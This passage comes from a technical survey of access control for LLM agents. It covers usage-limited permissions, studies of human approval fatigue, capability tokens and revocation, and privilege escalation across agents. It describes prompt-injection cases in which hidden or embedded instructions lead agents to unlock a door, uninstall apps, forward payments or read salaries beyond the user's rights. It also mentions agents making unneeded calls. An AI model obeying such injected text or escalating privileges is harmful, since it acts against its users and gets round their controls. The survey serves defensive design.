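Operators can also fix the most important limits themselves and let a model work within them, as Progent's generic policies and Trident's root policy allow. Noyan similarly proposes a maximum set of permissions for each role, with a classifier that selects permissions for the current task.

Mellafe Zuvic's rule suits payout accounts but would be hard to apply to a general assistant. Little theory exists to settle the cases in between. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) say in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that systems such as Progent remain hard to compare because they lack a shared formal foundation.

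### Permissions that run out

Progent can compare policies as sets of calls because, under a given policy, the same call always gets the same answer. This no longer works when permissions have usage limits. Shivakumar and colleagues, who designed Agenra, illustrate the problem with a task that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The policy lists two permissions in order:

1. One deletion of B.
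2. One deletion of A.

Agenra counts each call against the first matching permission that still has a use left. Suppose someone widens the first permission to allow one deletion of either A or B. This looks harmless because it only adds an option.

| Sequence of deletions | Original policy | After widening |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Allowed | Deleting B fails, because deleting A used up the first permission and the second doesn't cover B |
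| B, then A | Allowed | Allowed |
| A, then A again | The second deletion fails | Allowed, because each deletion uses a different permission |

The wider policy blocks a legitimate sequence and permits a forbidden one. Comparing individual calls would not reveal this, because both policies allow deleting either object first. A test that happened to delete B first would not reveal it either.

A better rule for choosing which permission a call uses up doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose one permission allows a single use of A or B, and another allows a single use of A or C. A call for A must use up one of them. If it uses up the first, a later call for B will fail, and if it uses up the second, a later call for C will fail. Without advance knowledge of later calls or a way to reassign earlier ones, the system will sometimes use up the wrong permission.

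Shivakumar and colleagues ask separately whether a revised policy still allows every sequence that the old one allowed and whether it allows anything forbidden. Agenra can certify the first property by finding a way to match every successful charge under the old policy with one under the new policy, however many calls the agent makes.

They tested this on 51 revisions that they wrote themselves, including reorderings, added and removed permissions, and changed limits. A separate program explored every possible sequence and found that 21 revisions preserved all the old sequences and 30 did not. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the 30. The policies were small, and the researchers do not claim that the revisions are representative of real maintenance work.

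A revision can be unsafe even if Agenra certifies it. One example application sends a report to Alice at most once. Raising the limit to two preserves every old sequence, so Agenra certifies the change, but the agent can then send the report twice if a reviewer approves both attempts. Someone still has to decide whether the task permits a second send.

### What people do when asked to approve

MiniScope relies on a person to recognize a request that doesn't fit the task, and so does Progent when its operator chooses human review. Recent evidence suggests that people often miss such requests.

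According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

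Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading because the prompts keep coming. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start, so asking less often would probably not be enough.

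*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, an action went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do almost anything.

Past approvals are also a poor guide to what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A system that turned past approvals into standing permissions could therefore keep allowing actions that the user approved only out of fatigue.

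Users can also write standing rules themselves. Yan (2026) tested whether such rules improve protection against agent overreach in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually, another relied on a model's review, and the third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

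The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. Its blocking rate was 20 percentage points below that of the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points) and 14.5 points below that of the group with automated review. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

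The three designs differed in several ways, so the study doesn't establish that the rules themselves made people less careful. It shows that people may use a policy editor mainly to put off decisions. Experienced users sometimes make the opposite mistake and grant overly broad permissions in advance. Anthropic reports that nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users have created a rule allowing some shell commands, and that many of these rules allow anything the Python or Node interpreter can run.

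Anthropic's alternative is to let a model review the calls. The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from Anthropic's experiment, far more than the testers did. Relying on this check makes the model part of the trusted computing base, even though it missed about one in nine of those commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

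Better prompts might make such reviews more useful. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may pay more attention to a few larger decisions, although they also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether an action can be undone, and Xu proposes that prompts list the alternative minimal grants. In the BigQuery example, the approver would then see that one permission allows writing and the other reaches 27 services.

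## Capability tokens that carry limited authority with each request

One way to restrict an agent to issue 745 on a GitLab server is to put the limit in the agent's credential. The agent presents a token, called a capability, that lets it call one tool, with only that issue number, for a few minutes. The server can then refuse everything else without knowing what the user asked for.

### From operating systems to signed tokens

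Dennis and Van Horn described capabilities in 1966, in a paper about computers that run several programs at once. In *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, Niyikiza (2026) credits them with the idea that an unforgeable token can carry authority. On a single computer, the operating system can prevent forgery. According to Miller and colleagues, nearly all capability systems separate capabilities from ordinary data, so a program can use a capability or pass it on but can't create one by writing the right bits.

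Agents and tools often run on different machines, with no common operating system to guard the tokens, so cryptography has to prevent forgery. In SPKI, a certificate format from the 1990s, each certificate specified a resource and a kind of access, and a valid signature showed that the permission was genuine.

Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder of a token restrict it further without asking the issuer. They use an HMAC, a short tag that a program computes from a message and a secret key. The issuer computes the first tag, and a holder who wants to add a restriction, called a caveat, uses that tag as the key for the next one:

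t₀ = HMAC(issuer's secret, token)

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "only issue 745")

The holder passes on the token, the caveat and t₁, but not t₀. The recipient can't remove the caveat, because the token without it is valid only with t₀. Deriving a weaker capability from a stronger one is called attenuation.

A service checks a macaroon by recomputing its tags from the issuer's secret, so it needs the secret or access to another service that has it. Anyone with the secret can also create new tokens, and Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, objects that this makes every verifier a potential forger. The risk may be acceptable inside one company, but it is a serious drawback when an agent uses tools from several.

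Biscuit, a token format from the Eclipse Foundation, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. A private key creates each signature, and the matching public key can only verify it. Holders restrict a token by appending signed blocks. The restrictions are written in a variant of Datalog, a logic language, so each verifier needs a program that can evaluate them. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a proposal for agent tokens, also objects that Biscuit's format comes from outside the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes standards such as OAuth.

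### Why a name and its authority should travel together

A capability combines a resource's name with the authority to use it. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority". They argue that no ACL system can have it, because an ACL points from the resource to its users, so programs need a separate way to name the resource.

In Hardy's story of the confused deputy, the user supplied the name of the billing file and the compiler supplied the authority to write to it. Miller and colleagues argue that this kind of confusion is likely whenever a program receives names and authority separately and has to combine them. If a request can name a file only by including a capability for it, nobody can direct the program to a file they couldn't use themselves.

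The stranger's text in issue 745 can name resources, but it can't give an agent authority to access them. If the agent's token covers the whole project, however, the text can still steer the agent to another issue. Niyikiza warns that any token for more than one resource allows this, so the protection depends on how narrow the token is.

Signed tokens also lack some of the properties that Miller and colleagues defend. Their strongest claims concern object capabilities, which are references that an operating system or programming language controls. They place SPKI in a weaker category, "capabilities as keys", for two reasons that also apply to signed tokens for agents:

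- The resource's name is readable text inside the certificate, so a program can handle the name without the authority. An agent's model similarly writes the issue number as text, and the orchestrator chooses a token to send with it. An orchestrator that carelessly tries every token it holds separates names from authority again.
- Anyone can copy a certificate and give it to anyone else. In an object-capability system, Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she already holds one that lets her reach Bob. A designer can therefore confine authority by making sure that Alice can't reach him.

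Newer designs address the copying problem with proof of possession, a signature showing that whoever presents a token also holds the key it is bound to.

### The case for access control lists

The owner of a GitLab project can look up who can delete it in one place, the project's ACL. With tokens, that information may be spread among the holders, and if holders can derive new tokens without telling the issuer, nobody may have a complete record.

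ACLs also make it easy to withdraw permission. The owner deletes an entry, and the next call fails. Miller and colleagues reply that capability systems can do this too. If Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol, she gives him a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes his messages to Carol. Alice can later switch the forwarder off, which cuts off Bob and anyone he has passed the capability to.

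Redell described the forwarder in 1974, and a later system implemented it. Jerry Leichter's 2015 complaint on a cryptography mailing list, that the paper by Miller and colleagues "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model, is therefore weak in this case. On a network, however, the forwarder has to be available for every call, because every call passes through it.

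The main difficulty with ACLs is keeping the list of principals up to date. Miller and colleagues say that ACLs are appealing because administrators can list subjects they know and can reason about, such as people. But an orchestrator may start a helper agent for a two-minute job, and a separate ACL entry for each helper would be hard to maintain. ACL systems have usually avoided this work by treating every program a user runs as that user, which gives the helper far too much authority. Subramanian and Sengupta prefer capabilities for agents partly because they expect many agents to be short-lived.

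Operators can combine access control lists (ACLs) with capabilities, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted that most real systems do. ACLs suit lasting permissions, such as the right to administer a project, while capability tokens suit authority that should end with a task.

### A draft standard for agent tokens

Niyikiza's Attenuating Authorization Tokens apply these ideas to tool calls. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the IETF, which lists it as an individual document, not the product of a working group. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, which provides the reference implementation. The first version appeared in March 2026, and the latest, from June 15, expires on December 17. *Agent Delegation Chain*, which appeared in September, uses a similar approach, and its stated aim is to converge with Niyikiza's draft.

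A chain begins when an agent sends its public key to an issuer and requests authority over certain tools. The issuer should check that the agent is entitled to them, but the draft leaves the method to each operator. The issuer then signs a root token, which sets the maximum authority for the whole chain. An agent that holds a token can derive a narrower one for another agent without contacting the issuer.

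In the draft's examples, a root token lets its holder read two quarterly reports and search an index. Two minutes later, the holder derives a token that lets another agent read only one report.

| | Root token | Derived token |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | The issuer, `auth.example.com` | The holder of the root token |
| `read_file` | The third-quarter or fourth-quarter report | The third-quarter report |
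| `search_index` | Any arguments | Not permitted |
| Delegation depth | 0, with a maximum of 3 | 1, with a maximum of 3 |
| Lifetime | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Link to parent | None | A hash of the root token |

A hash is a short value computed from data that changes if the data changes. Each token also contains its holder's public key.

If a token restricts any argument of a tool, the call must include every argument that the token lists and no others. To leave an argument unrestricted, the issuer must list it with a "wildcard". This rule closes the gaps that ScopeGate leaves for unlisted arguments and Claude Code leaves for omitted ones.

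### The six invariants

Every derived token must satisfy six conditions, which the draft calls invariants:

1. **Delegation authority.** The holder of the parent token must have signed the derived token.
2. **Depth.** The depth increases by exactly one with each derivation and can't exceed the maximum. A holder can lower the maximum but can't raise it.
3. **Lifetime.** The derived token can't expire later than its parent.
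4. **Capability.** The derived token can't permit any call that its parent forbids.
5. **Linkage.** The derived token contains a hash of its parent.
6. **Proof of possession.** The agent making the call must show that it holds the private key for the last token in the chain.

The linkage condition is needed because a signature doesn't always identify a token's parent. Suppose an agent holds tokens A and B for two tasks that need the same tools, and derives token C from A. The same key would verify C's signature under either parent, so someone could present C as if it came from B and attach the call to the wrong task, and perhaps to the wrong approval. The hash prevents this because it matches only A.

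The fourth condition limits authority. If C(T) is the set of tool calls, including their arguments, that token T permits, then

C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

Progent applies this test to policy updates using a solver, while the draft compares restrictions using fixed rules. For example, a derived list of permitted values must be a subset of the parent's list, and a derived list of forbidden values must include everything on the parent's. An enforcement point has to reject any combination of restriction types that the rules don't cover.

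Fixed rules are simple and predictable, but they reject some tokens that are narrower than their parent. Suppose a parent token allows comments on every issue except issue 1. A token for issue 745 alone would be narrower, but the basic rules don't allow an exact value to replace a list of exclusions. The holder could only add more exclusions, and might therefore pass on more authority than the task needs. Issuers can avoid the problem by listing what they permit instead of what they forbid.

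Niyikiza describes the fourth condition as new, while the others rely on well-established techniques. A formal check of the rules, still under way, has found no counterexamples in cases with up to eight restrictions and eight values. This is useful evidence but not a proof for larger cases.

### Checking a chain without the issuer

The enforcement point needs the chain of tokens, the proposed call, the agent's proof of possession and the issuer's public key, which the operator installs beforehand. It then works through these steps:

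1. It rejects chains that are too large or contain the same token twice.
2. It checks the root token's signature with the issuer's public key, then its depth, lifetime and other required fields.
3. For each parent and child, it checks the child's signature with the key in the parent token, then applies the conditions on depth, lifetime, capability and linkage.
4. It compares the proposed call with the last token, including every argument value.
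5. It checks the proof of possession.
6. It allows the call if every check succeeds.

None of these steps requires a connection to the issuer. In the example, the agent can read the third-quarter report. If the agent follows an instruction in a document to open the fourth-quarter report, the call fails at step 4, even though the root token permits it.

For each call, the agent signs a new proof containing the last token's identifier, the tool's name, the exact arguments and the time. The enforcement point compares these details with the call it receives, so a program that intercepts the proof can't use it for a different file. The signed arguments serve a similar purpose to Silverlock's frozen request.

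Neil Madden (2026) asked on the IETF's OAuth mailing list what would prevent an agent at the end of a chain from presenting the root token instead of its own. In Niyikiza's design, the parent tokens remain valid and travel with the chain. By contrast, a macaroon's recipient can't go back to the broader version, because the previous holder has withheld the earlier tag.

Niyikiza replied that a copy of the root token is useless without its holder's private key. The parent token deliberately stays valid because an orchestrator may need to derive separate tokens for several agents and keep making its own calls. Requiring the private key answers the question as long as each agent has its own. If an orchestrator and its helpers share a key, a helper can use the broader token. Niyikiza acknowledged that the design lacks the protection macaroons get from discarding the earlier tag, and said the draft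 would add this comparison.

Someone who captures a proof could still repeat the same call for about 60 seconds. Repeating a file read may be harmless, but repeating a payment call could pay a bill twice. For calls with side effects, the draft therefore requires the enforcement point to keep a record of the proofs it has accepted, though verification still doesn't involve the issuer. If several enforcement points would accept the same chain, they need to share the record or require each proof to specify its intended recipient.

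The commenting agent could use a token that lets it comment only on issue 745, with any text. A server that checked the token would refuse a comment on issue 746. But the draft doesn't define how to send a chain of tokens to the server, and the server needs new code to check the chain. The chain is also often too large for the request headers that usually carry credentials, so Niyikiza recommends putting it in the request body.

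### AgentCap's token for each call

AgentCap (Suresh and Gao, 2026) places a wrapper between the agent and its MCP tools. The agent proposes each call and declares its purpose, which the paper calls the intent. A policy engine then decides whether to issue a token for that call, and a gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

The policy engine checks seven conditions in order. In the published banking policy, the grant for `send_money` works like this:

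| Condition | Requirement for `send_money` |
|---|---|
| The agent is not in a sandbox | The same for every grant |
| The tool is in the policy's catalogue | The tool writes to `bank_account/transfers` |
| Protected arguments have an acceptable source | The recipient can't come only from untrusted content |
| The policy permits the declared intent | `pay_bill` or `send_payment` |
| The agent's trust score is high enough | At least 0.8 |
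| The agent holds tokens for any earlier steps the grant requires | A valid token for `get_balance` from the same session |
| The token would not complete a forbidden combination | The grant belongs to the group `financial_write` |

If all seven hold, the agent receives a token for one call within 30 seconds.

The check on sources handles a case that a fixed list of recipients can't. Suppose a transaction record contains an instruction to send money to an attacker. Even if the declared intent is acceptable, the policy engine refuses the token because the recipient's name appears only in the record, which the policy labels as untrusted. If the user had also named that recipient in the task, the payment could go ahead. The check depends on correct labels, and Suresh and Gao say AgentCap can't compensate for a source that the policy's author wrongly trusts.

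The check on intent is limited because the model supplies the intent, and a misled model can declare `pay_bill` for any payment. Suresh and Gao use the declaration to tie the token to one approved purpose, so the agent can't use the token for another. They don't treat the declaration as evidence of good behavior.

Before the call runs, the gateway checks the token's signature, expiry, revocation status and remaining number of calls. It also checks that the right agent is presenting the token and that the action and resource match. But the published token format has no field for the recipient or the amount, and the resource for `send_money` covers transfers in general. The system therefore relies on its wrapper to send the gateway the same arguments that the policy engine approved. Suresh and Gao treat the wrapper as trusted. Niyikiza's design requires less trust here because the agent signs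 the arguments of each call.

An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session if the policy allows delegation between their agent types. The new token must have the same action and resource as its parent. It can't last longer or allow more calls than the parent, and it must allow fewer further delegations. A supervisor with a token for transfers can therefore give a worker fewer calls, but can't use the token to limit the worker to one recipient.

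### A trust score that changes with behavior

AgentCap gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.8 by default. Each refused request, or completed call that the surrounding system labels anomalous, multiplies the score by 0.7. Three in a row have this effect:

| Anomalies | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.8 | The agent starts with normal authority |
| 1 | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.560 | The agent keeps its general authority to write |
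| 2 | 0.560 × 0.7 | 0.392 | The agent loses authority to write |
| 3 | 0.392 × 0.7 | 0.274 | AgentCap revokes all its authority and places it in a sandbox |

A normal outcome raises the score t to t + 0.01(1 − t), so trust recovers much more slowly than it falls. This limits an agent that keeps probing the policy for gaps.

By default, the `send_money` grant requires a score of at least 0.8, which is also the agent's starting score. If the agent proposes a payment before it has checked the balance, the policy engine refuses the call, the score falls to 0.560, and the agent can't make any payment until it recovers, which would take 79 normal outcomes in a row. Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings and report that the legitimate request in each trial remained authorized, so other grants may leave more margin. An attacker might also use the score to stop an agent from working, since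 three refused calls are enough to place it in a sandbox.

### One hop or several in AIP

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), published in March, uses two token formats. For a single hop, such as an agent calling a tool directly, it uses an ordinary signed token that lists the permitted tools, a budget and an expiry time. The holder can't narrow this token. If the agent needs to delegate, the issuer has to replace it with a Biscuit token, to which each agent can add a block.

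Prakash illustrates the longer form with a user who wants research on climate policy:

1. The user's system signs the first block. It permits searching and email, sets a budget of $5, allows up to three delegations and expires after 30 minutes.
2. The orchestrator adds a block for a specialist agent. It permits only searching, lowers the budget to $1 and records the reason for the delegation.
3. The specialist sends the token with its call to a search server. The server obtains the user system's public key from an identity document on the web, then checks the signatures and restrictions.
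4. When it has finished, the specialist can add a block recording the cost and a hash of the result.

With the final block, the token records the work as well as granting permission. The specialist signs this block, so it shows what the specialist reported but not whether the report is true.

AIP's simplest set of restrictions covers the tool, budget, delegation depth and expiry time, but not the tool's other arguments. Such a token for the GitLab commenting tool would therefore permit comments on any issue. AIP's more expressive rules allow further conditions but make the check more complicated.

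The budget is also a limit written into each token. The server checks that the limit isn't negative but doesn't add up what the agent has spent. An orchestrator with $5 could give $5 to each of two agents, much as Zhou and Zhang's two purchasing agents each bought the one item the user wanted. Prakash leaves enforcing a total to the software running the agents.

The three designs differ most in what a derived token can restrict and how quickly someone can cancel it.

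| | Niyikiza's draft | AgentCap | AIP with Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What delegation can narrow | Tools, arguments, lifetime and depth | Number of calls, lifetime and depth | Tools, budget and expiry, with further conditions possible |
| Protection against a copied token | A signature for each call | A check of the agent's identity and the remaining calls | Expiry, with encrypted connections as the main defense |
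| Cancellation before expiry | Outside the draft | The gateway checks for revocation | An optional revocation list that the reference software doesn't enforce |

### Offline verification and prompt revocation

An enforcement point that verifies tokens offline can't detect that a permission has changed since the issuer signed the token. If a user starts a task at 10:00 with a root token that lasts an hour, then cancels the task at 10:05, an enforcement point that relies only on the token chain will keep accepting calls until 11:00. The token is the remembered result of an earlier check, and Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to treat such results with scepticism.

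Niyikiza considers this trade-off inherent in offline verification and recommends short token lifetimes, with the last token in a chain lasting about as long as one tool call and the root token only as long as the task. The root token's lifetime matters more if the orchestrator misbehaves, because the orchestrator can keep deriving new tokens for other agents until the root token expires, however short-lived those new tokens are.

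Subramanian and Sengupta show why a user may need to cancel sooner. In their example, a user gives a travel agent called Atlas a budget of $5,000. Atlas lets another agent, Skyway, hold flights worth up to $1,500 but not pay for them. If the user changes the plan, Atlas revokes Skyway's token and issues a new one. The user can also revoke Atlas's own token as an emergency stop. But if the airline checks tokens entirely offline, it may keep accepting Skyway's old token. Subramanian and Sengupta say revocation is then "extremely hard or even impossible".

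They suggest three compromises:

- **Short-lived tokens.** Each token lasts about five minutes, and the agent has to request another when it expires. Revocation takes effect when the issuer refuses, so the agent may keep its authority for up to five minutes.
- **Checking the parents.** Each token refers to its parent, and the service checks whether every token in the chain is still valid. Revoking Atlas's token then also stops Skyway, but a longer chain takes longer to check.
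- **A cryptographic accumulator.** The issuer publishes a compact value that represents all the valid tokens, and each token includes evidence that it belongs to the set. A revoked token fails the check once the service has the updated value. This avoids walking the chain, but the cryptography is harder to manage.

All three require someone to contact another service. Subramanian and Sengupta think the extra delay is usually acceptable because network access is widespread. Prakash prefers tokens that last less than an hour, without a separate system for revoking them. But an agent that can make several calls a minute could use such a token many times within an hour.

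AgentCap gives up offline authorization. Anyone with the policy engine's public key can check a token's signature, but only a gateway with current records can check whether someone has revoked the token or the agent has used up its calls. Revocation can therefore take effect on the next call, but the gateway has to be available and its records up to date.

The choice can depend on the call. When a call reads a public report, a few minutes of outdated permission may matter less than a tool that stops working whenever the issuer is unreachable. A payment justifies a fresh revocation check. Niyikiza's draft already requires the enforcement point to record accepted proofs for payments and other calls with side effects, so checking a revocation list for the same calls may be a small addition.

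## Escalation through other agents and through combinations of permitted calls

The checks described so far decide whether one agent may make one call. An agent can get around them by asking a more privileged agent to make the call, and calls that are each permitted can still cause harm in combination. To cover both cases, a definition of privilege escalation has to apply to the whole task.

### A definition that needs an oracle

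Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, give such a definition. For a user's request q, they write T(q) for the smallest set of actions that would fulfil it. An action is either a tool call, including its argument values, or a message from one agent to another. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action τ outside that set:

τ ∉ T(q)

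If the user asks for a comment on issue 745, T(q) contains a call that posts it there. A comment on issue 746 is outside the set, and so is a message asking another agent to delete the project, even if that agent refuses.

Only an oracle, an imaginary source that is always right, could supply T(q). Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a real system often can't determine this set in advance. For example, the actions that Alice's to-do list requires depend on an email the agent hasn't read yet. There may also be more than one smallest set, as with the two BigQuery permissions that Xu compared.

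Taken literally, the definition also covers unnecessary calls that do no harm. The models in the OverAct tests made such calls with no attacker present, and each one would count as an escalation. Ji and colleagues exclude these cases by assuming that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to. Practical rules can therefore only approximate their definition.

### The salary database

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe a logged-in user who asks an agent to "show me all employee salaries". The user isn't permitted to read the personnel database, but the agent is, for administrative work. If the database's ACL includes the agent, the query succeeds, and the attack needs no injected text or stolen credential.

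This case also exposes a gap in the definition by Ji and colleagues. The request requires reading the salaries, so the query belongs to T(q) unless the oracle also accounts for what the user is allowed to see. Siu and colleagues instead compare the agent's permissions with the user's, and count the agent as a confused deputy because it accesses data the user is not allowed to see.

The database can make that comparison only if each request identifies the person who originally asked. If every request arrives under the agent's name, the database has to treat the head of personnel and a curious colleague alike.

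*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) similarly defines a deputy as confused if it answers a user's request by using a privilege that the user lacks. Hardy's compiler met this definition when it overwrote the billing file, but also whenever it recorded usage statistics, as its license was meant to allow. The definition therefore includes some services that work as intended. For example, a company might want an agent to tell any employee the average salary without showing the individual records. Requiring the original requester to hold every permission the agent uses would rule this out, so the company needs a rule about which results the agent may give to whom.

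### When the requester is another agent

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure between agents. An agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it to act, and the second agent treats the request as a legitimate instruction. In some systems, an agent can also configure and launch a new agent with more authority than it has, then delegate the forbidden action to the new agent.

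Ji and colleagues demonstrated the problem in AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to each other. They installed a web search agent with hidden instructions to send a request to unlock the front door before each search. The search agent had no access to the lock, but another agent with access received the message and opened the door. A search agent without such hidden instructions can cause the same result by passing on an instruction it found in a web page. An ACL on the lock doesn't help, because the agent that calls the lock is on the list.

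A request can also lose its limits as it moves between agents. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user authorizes an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment, and the orchestrator passes that request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own authority is read-only. The payment service makes the payment because the finance agent has a valid credential.

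Suresh and Gao treat messages between agents in AgentCap as information that carries no authority, so the search agent can't give the lock agent a permission it lacks. However, the lock agent may be entitled to its own token for opening the door, and it could use that token at the search agent's request. To prevent this, the lock agent would have to use the requester's authority for the requester's jobs, just as Hardy wanted the compiler's user to supply a capability for the output file.

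### Carrying the requester's identity to the tool

An on-behalf-of token keeps the user's name attached to the request. According to *AI Identity* (2026), an agent gets one by presenting its own credential and the user's token to an authorization server, which issues a new token that names the user and the agent in separate fields. For the salary request, the database would receive both names and could refuse because the user lacks access.

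*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) extends this to chains of agents. Each agent that forwards the request exchanges the token again, which adds another layer to the record of who acted for whom. According to the paper, the most common configuration mistake is in the first exchange. The server should check that the user's original token was meant for the agent, but administrators often set it to look for the gateway's name instead.

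*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) goes further and requires cryptographic evidence linking the authority at every step to a grant by a person. The grant's limits matter as much as the person's identity. In the invoice example, the user may well be allowed to pay invoices, so a token that correctly named the user would not stop the payment. The payment service would also need evidence that the user had authorized only reading.

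In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) built a prototype that checks both who sent the current request and what authority came with it. Their example is a simulated medical reimbursement that passes from a client through the patient's, hospital's and insurer's agents. The Agent2Agent protocol that connects these agents treats each step as a new request, so the insurer's agent directly authenticates only the hospital's agent.

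The prototype rejected 14 of 15 kinds of tampering, including impersonation, altered amounts and repeated requests. In the remaining test, the patient's agent had delegated authority to the hospital's agent, and the researchers expanded that authority to include approving reimbursements. The prototype's path check accepted the change because it examined the order of the agents and the final destination, but not whether each agent passed on only authority it had received. Niyikiza's fourth invariant requires that last check. Donno and colleagues ran this test on the path check alone, so it doesn't show that an outsider could get such a request through the whole system.

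A separate experiment gave the attacker more power by letting the hospital's agent hold the secret key that all components used to create or check evidence of authority. The agent raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000 and produced new evidence, which the insurer's agent accepted. Prakash's objection to macaroons applies here too, since anyone who can verify evidence with a shared key can also forge it. The insurer needs evidence that only the source of the authority could have signed. A design that relies on an orchestrator for information about the requester fails similarly if the orchestrator supplies false information.

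### Permitted calls that combine

Even a tool that can identify the original requester may not have information about the agent's other calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. The user may be entitled to do both, and each tool's ACL may include the agent, but together the calls can disclose the file.

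Two agents can together do what neither could do alone. Ji and colleagues point to an older problem on Android phones, where an app with access to email credentials passes them to one with internet access, which can then leak them.

An agent can cause harm by combining information it is allowed to read, even if it sends nothing out. A personal assistant that can read a calendar, location data, emails and contacts may infer a relationship that none of these sources reveals by itself. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a review of a company's liabilities in which a retrieval agent is allowed to read several collections of documents separately but may lack the authority to combine them for a summary.

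Changes to a system can also be dangerous in combination. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that copies a sensitive file into a repository and later opens the repository's permissions to everyone. Each action may serve the user's task, so a check of whether the next action is useful can miss the danger created by the file already in the repository.

Ji and colleagues' definition covers the leaked file because T(q) includes argument values, and it would contain an email with the file's contents only if the task required one. An ordinary ACL doesn't record where an email's contents came from, and published designs are meant to supply that information in several ways.

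| Control | What it examines | When it acts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules over paths | The route information took through agents and tools | Before each call | Harm along a path that no rule describes |
| Forbidden combinations | The permissions held in one session | When an agent requests a permission | Combinations that nobody listed |
| Static analysis across agents | Each agent's permissions and connections | Before deployment | What data the agents actually exchange |
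| Information-flow labels | Who may read the data and whether its source is trusted | Before each call | Facts revealed by the choice of calls |

### SEAgent's labels and graph

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent to apply rules to the path information takes. It starts with labels on everything that can supply or receive information.

| Labelled item | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Tool | Whether it acts on something local, external or physical; whether it reads, writes or executes; its sensitivity; and whether its output is trusted and personal |
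| Agent | Whether it comes from a verified source |
| Database of retrieved text | Whether its contents are trusted and personal |

During a task, SEAgent builds a graph whose points are users, agents, tools and databases. An arrow shows that information has moved from one to another. In one example, a user asks a messaging agent to read a new text message:

1. SEAgent draws an arrow from the user to the messaging agent.
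2. The agent calls the tool that reads messages, and SEAgent records the call and the returned text.
3. The message contains an instruction to have another agent uninstall Slack. The messaging agent forwards it to the settings agent, which adds another arrow.
4. The settings agent proposes the uninstall call. SEAgent adds the call to the graph, compares the path with its rules and blocks the call before it runs.

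Each rule has a path pattern, a condition on the labels along the path, and an action, which is to deny the call, ask the user or allow it. The four rules that Ji and colleagues used in their tests all deny calls:

- **Untrusted tool output.** Output from an external, unfiltered source may not lead to a tool that writes or executes with moderate or high sensitivity.
- **Personal data.** Highly sensitive personal data may not lead to the tool that sends email.
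- **Untrusted databases.** Text from an unfiltered database may not lead to any tool above low sensitivity.
- **Unverified agents.** An unverified agent may not cause a call to any tool above low sensitivity, whether directly or through another agent.

The last rule blocks the attack on the front door because SEAgent labels the search agent as unverified and the lock as highly sensitive, and the graph connects them through the lock agent. The rule applies regardless of the lock agent's own permissions.

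### What SEAgent's rules depend on

The graph shows that information reached an agent, but not whether the agent used it. Suppose the GitLab agent reads issue 745 and then posts the comment the user requested. Under SEAgent's criteria, the issue is unfiltered external text, and posting a comment is probably moderately sensitive because it can affect the user's reputation. The rule on untrusted tool output would then block the comment, even if the issue contained nothing malicious. An operator could write a narrower rule, and Ji and colleagues present their four rules as a starting point.

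SEAgent checks more specific rules first and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it allows the call, so a harmful path that nobody anticipated goes through. Progent would block the call. When a SEAgent rule requires the user's decision, one option is "Always allow this pattern", which creates a specific rule that takes priority over broader ones. A user tired of prompts could use this option to create a lasting exception to a general prohibition. Claude Code prevents this by always applying deny rules first.

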